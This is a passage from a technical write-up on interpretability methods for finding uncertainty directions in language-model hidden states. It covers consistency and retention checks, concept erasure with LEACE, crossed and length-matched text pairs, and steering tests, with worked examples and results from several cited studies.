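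Measuring length as a token count gives all three erasers something to fit, because a certain text about one topic can be shorter than an uncertain text about another. But the erasers estimate the effect of length largely by comparing different passages, such as a short recipe with a long court case, while the difference vectors come from deleting one sentence from a passage. If these two kinds of length difference shift the hidden state in different directions, some of the effect of length will survive erasure, and high retention may still be due to it.

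The original pairs cannot show whether this has happened, because length and answerability change together in every pair. Separating the two requires other texts, such as short passages that contain the answer and long passages that lack it.

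## What a failed or passed check implies, and how to repair the data

Neither check has a universal threshold. In the table, low consistency means that the difference vectors mostly point in different directions, even if a sign-flip test gives a small p-value. High retention means that erasing the nuisance reduces the uncertainty probe's performance by little more than a control erasure does.

| Consistency | Retention | Explanations still open | Next test |
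|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The pairs share an effect of uncertainty, or a nuisance that nobody erased | Neutral edits; a probe tested on new topics |
| High | Low | The pairs share the erased nuisance, the labels are correlated, or the model stores both properties in overlapping directions | Both checks again on balanced data |
| Low | High | The pairs mix several kinds of uncertainty, or a common effect is small next to the scatter | Consistency within each kind; sign agreement on new pairs |
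| Low | Low | The layer or token is wrong, the edits failed, the code is nonlinear, or the probe read only the nuisance | Other layers and tokens; a nonlinear probe; reading the pairs by hand |

If the probe barely beats chance before erasure, retention is a ratio of two small numbers and should be ignored.

The table is based on reasoning rather than recorded results. A limited search of papers since June 2025 found no study that runs both checks on one paired uncertainty dataset, though one may well exist. Cho and colleagues erased correctness itself rather than a nuisance variable. The closest design found, in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), concerns other concepts, such as negation. It erases a concept from BERT with LEACE and measures how much the distances between minimal-pair partners shrink, with random erasures as a control. However, these distances don't measure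 whether the differences point in the same direction.

### Why the pairs may disagree

The easiest first step is to try other layers and tokens, since this needs no new texts. Kumaran and colleagues found that a linear probe at the last token before the answer explained about 20% of the variance in the confidence that Gemma 3 27B later stated, while a probe at the newline after the answer explained about 75%. Anyone who had probed only the earlier token would have concluded that the model represents confidence weakly.

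The effect of an erasure also depends on the layer. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy on an inference task from 59% to 45.7%. Erasing it at the deep layers slightly improved performance on average.

When the effect is small and the scatter is large, the cosine is low but sign agreement on new pairs is high. Matching the partners more closely then fixes the problem faster than adding more texts, as Merin's comparison of minimal pairs with tens of thousands of separate questions suggests.

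A nonlinear code is harder to recognise. Suppose missing information moves the hidden state up along some axis in texts about people and down along it in texts about objects. With equal numbers of both, the mean pairwise cosine is about zero and a linear probe fails, but the first singular value accounts for a large share of the total. A small neural network could learn the rule, but a few hundred pairs may be too few to train it. Splitting the pairs by topic is often a better test, because the effect in this example is linear within each group.

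### Evidence for several kinds of uncertainty

Pairs can also disagree because they contain different kinds of uncertainty. Nikas and colleagues allowed for this by computing a separate direction for each of four classes of ambiguity. One class was scopal ambiguity, as in "The novel has not been banned in many schools", which can mean that many schools permit the novel or that few schools ban it. Of their 907 training pairs, 497 were pragmatic, 244 lexical, 90 scopal and 76 syntactic, so a single mean over all the pairs would have mostly reflected pragmatic ambiguity.

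They made this split because the classes might have distinct representations, so the split itself is not evidence that they do. When they measured confidence from output probabilities, the best steering vector for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was the scopal one on MMLU, the lexical one on TruthfulQA and the syntactic one on AmbigQA. But they picked each vector from many configurations, and steering with ambiguity vectors did not consistently beat steering with random directions.

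*U-Space* has somewhat better evidence. Braun and colleagues wrote twelve pairs for each of four categories, then translated each category's mean difference into words with a linear map from hidden states to the model's vocabulary. The ambiguity direction matched "ambiguous", the incompleteness direction matched "cannot" and "unable to", and the direction for conflicting evidence matched "controversial". The best match for each direction had a cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with about 0.06 for random directions.

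Braun and colleagues read these three directions at the end of the model's reasoning, just before the answer, so the words may partly reflect how the model was about to reply. They read the fourth, "general uncertainty", at the end of the prompt. One of its pairs contrasts a kitten that weighs 9 kilograms with one that weighs 4, and its top words include "weird", "bizarre" and "prank", so this direction looks more like implausibility than uncertainty.

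Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) make the broadest claim, in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*. For each of 16 question-answering datasets, they trained a linear probe to predict whether a model would answer correctly, and treated the probe's weights as an uncertainty direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all of these directions were close to perpendicular. Most probes did well on their own dataset but fell to near chance on the others. The main exceptions were the probes for the three maths datasets and for factual questions, which often transferred to other datasets of the same type.

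Near-zero cosines between probe weights are weaker evidence of different directions than they seem, because the weights are noisy. Two probes that are each trained on 1,000 texts in 4,096 dimensions, and are each 70% accurate on new texts, have an expected cosine of only about 0.23 even if their true direction is the same. This figure assumes normally distributed states, whitened coordinates and equally common classes.

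Noise of this kind would not explain why the probes failed on other datasets, since two noisy estimates of one direction should transfer about equally well. But Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, and that accuracy can fall to chance just because one dataset's states score higher overall. The datasets also differ in what makes their questions hard, so some of the "types of uncertainty" could be different nuisances, such as recognising an obscure topic in one dataset and a long calculation in another. The probes transferred better in instruction-tuned models, so the number of separate directions may also depend on training.

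### Splitting the pairs by kind

To test for several kinds, label each pair with its kind and compare cosines within kinds to cosines between them. Let $c_{jj}$ be the mean pairwise cosine within kind $j$, and $c_{jk}$ the mean cosine between a difference vector of kind $j$ and one of kind $k$. The cosine between the underlying shared directions is then approximately

$$\cos(s_j, s_k) \approx \frac{c_{jk}}{\sqrt{c_{jj}\,c_{kk}}} .$$

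Scatter lowers both the numerator and the denominator, so dividing by the within-kind cosines corrects for it. In the earlier worked example, pairs with a shared part of length 3 and a scatter of 27 had a mean pairwise cosine of 0.25. If half the pairs belong to a second kind with a perpendicular direction, the mean cosine over all pairs falls to about 0.125. Sign agreement can stay near 100%, because the overall mean difference vector still has a cosine of 0.71 with each kind's direction. Checking sign agreement therefore can't replace splitting the pairs by kind.

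We would also need this information to interpret the cosines between the *U-Space* categories, but it is missing. If the mean pairwise cosine within each category were 0.25, the corrected cosines between categories would be 0.64 to 0.81, which suggests related but distinct directions. If it were 0.1, two of the three corrected cosines would exceed 1, which would mean only that we could not detect a difference between the directions from the data.

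Shuffling the kind labels among the pairs gives a baseline for the gap between the within-kind and between-kind cosines. If the gap with the real labels is no larger than in most shuffles, there is no evidence for separate kinds.

A text that appears in several pairs can distort the comparison. Nikas and colleagues paired each ambiguous sentence with every available clarification, so two difference vectors can contain the same uncertain hidden state, which makes them more similar. The comparison should exclude cosines between difference vectors that share a text.

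A nuisance variable can also make the kinds of uncertainty look alike if they all share it, or different if it is specific to one. In seven of the eight examples that Nikas and colleagues print, the clear sentence is longer than the ambiguous one, and a shared effect of length would make all four classes look alike. If one kind is always about shipments and another always about bank accounts, topic would make them look different. The best safeguard is to write every kind of edit for every passage. In the ferry passage, one could delete the year of purchase, add a second source that gives 1992, or mention two ferries and ask about "the ferry".

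### Why retention may be low

Low retention has three possible causes: the probe relied on the nuisance, the nuisance and uncertainty are correlated in the data, or the model stores the two in overlapping directions. To tell these apart, one can repeat the test on a subset in which every combination of labels is equally common.

| Cause of low retention | Probe on balanced data, before erasure | Retention on balanced data |
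|---|---|---|
| The probe read the nuisance | near chance | not meaningful |
| The labels were correlated, but the signal is real | above chance | high |
| The directions overlap | above chance | still low |

In the earlier example of correlated labels, balancing the data would raise retention from 57% to about 100% but discard 60% of the texts.

Better pairs would not remove overlap between two effects, because the overlap is not a fault of the data. Suppose a missing answer and a short passage each shift the state by a vector of length 2, the two vectors are 30 degrees apart, and other variation has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Even when length and answerability are unrelated in the data, erasing length removes about 48% of the variance that a linear probe can explain. The mean difference correctly points along the effect of a missing answer, but it would make a poor detector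 because a short passage raises its score 87% as much as a missing answer does.

When Zhang and colleagues erased spatial extent in the astronomy experiment, redshift also became harder to decode. Correlated labels may explain this, since distant galaxies tend to look more compact, but overlapping directions may also explain it. A sample in which extent and redshift are unrelated would help to distinguish the two explanations.

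### What passing both checks leaves open

An eraser removes only the nuisances that someone has labelled. If every uncertain passage lacks a number, erasing length and topic won't remove that confound. A text-only baseline that uses word counts can reveal this sort of problem.

Nonlinear traces can also be large. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* reports a test in which the score for predicting an attribute was 88.0 before LEACE and 84.5 after, where guessing would give 50. A linear probe could not have scored 84.5 after LEACE on the data used to fit the eraser. Such traces matter mainly when the uncertainty detector is a neural network.

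Passing also does not show which sense of uncertainty the direction represents. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a maths question to which a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. Semantic uncertainty, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, is therefore low, yet the hidden state lies near the uncertain direction. This is a false alarm if uncertainty means disagreement between samples, but a success if it means likely error. Scoring the direction on the same texts against answerability, correctness, agreement between samples and hedging can show which sense it tracks.

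### Whether the model uses the signal

A probe can find information that has no effect on the model's answer. In a study of verbal confidence, for example, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions and asked it for a confidence category. Linear probes could decode both correctness and stated confidence at many tokens, including a colon in the instructions and a token just after the newline that follows the answer. Steering at either of these two tokens had no effect on stated confidence, but steering at the newline itself did.

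Other interventions gave consistent results. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer with averaged activations, stated confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original hidden state at the newline, in a single layer, brought back part of the confidence, while restoring the state at the next token brought back almost none. They also moved newline states between questions. A state from a low-confidence answer lowered the confidence stated for a high-confidence one, which is hard to explain if the newline holds only the content of the answer.

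If intervening on one token has no effect, this shows only that the model does not depend on that token alone, because the information may reach the output by several routes. With a long prompt, stopping the final token from attending to the newline changed nothing. With a much shorter prompt, the same intervention changed the model's reported confidence in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for a control token. In the long prompt, the information probably passed through intermediate tokens.

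Once a direction has passed both checks, we can test it by adding it to the hidden state and seeing whether the model declines to answer or lowers its stated confidence. Both random directions of the same length and a nuisance direction are necessary as controls. Nikas and colleagues used 20 random directions and one sentiment direction.

### Crossed pairs

The strongest repair is to write new texts in which the nuisance varies independently of uncertainty. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) used this approach to separate two properties that could each affect a syntax probe, the distance between words and the depth of nesting. In some of its sentences, depth changes while distance stays the same. Both properties strongly affected accuracy.

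For the ferry data, one can cross two passages with two questions:

| | "In what year did the company buy the Marlin?" | "In what year did the company paint the Marlin?" |
|---|---|---|
| "The company bought it in 1987." | certain | uncertain |
| "The company painted it in 1987." | uncertain | certain |

Every sentence appears once among the certain texts and once among the uncertain ones, so length, topic and single words can't predict the label. The remaining difference is whether the verb in the question matches the one in the passage. A model could detect this match without understanding the question or the passage, so some questions should use a synonym for the passage's verb, such as "acquire".

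Adding "It carries forty cars" to a second copy of all four texts makes length unrelated to uncertainty, so erasing one no longer conflicts with keeping the other. The extra copies also show whether a missing answer has the same effect in long and short texts.

Crossing also helps with the prompt format. Nikas and colleagues asked the model to answer "Yes" if a sentence was ambiguous and "No" otherwise, and read the hidden state shortly before the answer. Their mean differences may therefore include a shift from "No" to "Yes". Asking in half of the prompts whether the sentence is clear, rather than ambiguous, would cancel this shift.

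An easier version is to make the uncertain text longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half. In the earlier mixture of uncertainty and text length, this would improve the mean difference as much as removing the length direction did. But the mean pairwise cosine would fall from 0.25 to 0.03, because the length effect would have opposite signs in different pairs. Since a successful repair can make the result of the consistency check much worse, consistency alone is not a sound basis for choosing between datasets.

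### Matching and binning

If new texts are not an option, one can keep only pairs whose members have nearly the same length, or compare texts within narrow length bins. This is weaker than crossing because it depends on which texts already exist, and it may discard most of them. Matching lengths can also change other properties. For example, Han truncated answers, which removed their hedges.

Binning is also useful for evaluation. In *U-Space*, Braun and colleagues divided each model's answers into ten bins by token count, computed the AUROC for detecting wrong answers in each bin, and took the weighted average. Their score, U-Lens, multiplies a hidden-state score by the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions. The hidden-state score comes from lists of words such as "ambiguous" and "doubtless", not from the paired prompts. The table shows averages over three models and includes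 retention, calculated the same way as for erasure.

| Score | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, length-matched | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.686 | 0.524 | 0.13 |
| TokUR (five passes, four with altered weights) | 0.696 | 0.602 | 0.52 |
| Direction from *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* | 0.688 | 0.633 | 0.71 |
| Hidden-state part of U-Lens | 0.710 | 0.669 | 0.80 |
| Entropy alone | 0.673 | 0.659 | 0.92 |
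| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.692 | 0.91 |

Before matching, counting tokens worked about as well as most of the other methods. After matching, U-Lens lost only 0.018 on average, but its hidden-state part lost 0.042, so the combined score understates how much the hidden-state signal depends on length. The average loss is also small partly because U-Lens rose from 0.657 to 0.683 in Magistral, while it fell by 0.048 in Gemma 4 and 0.033 in Qwen3.5.

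Token count still scored slightly above chance after matching because answers in the same bin differ a little in length. Narrower bins would reduce this, but each would contain fewer answers. Matching may also remove a real signal if a model writes more because it is unsure.

### Erasure as a repair

Erasure needs no new pairs, but it is the weakest repair because of the limits already described. Deleting the direction of greatest variance needs no labels, but when Fan and colleagues tried it on their document embeddings, the gains were less consistent than with LEACE, and performance on a general benchmark fell sharply.

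A mean difference computed from erased states must also be applied to erased states. In the two-dimensional example, LEACE turned every state $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_2, x_2)$, so any mean difference computed afterwards points along $(1, 1)$. Projecting an unerased state onto that direction gives a score proportional to $x_1 + x_2$, which still covaries with the nuisance. Erasing the state first makes the score proportional to $x_2$, which removes that covariance. Anyone who publishes such a direction should therefore publish the eraser with it.
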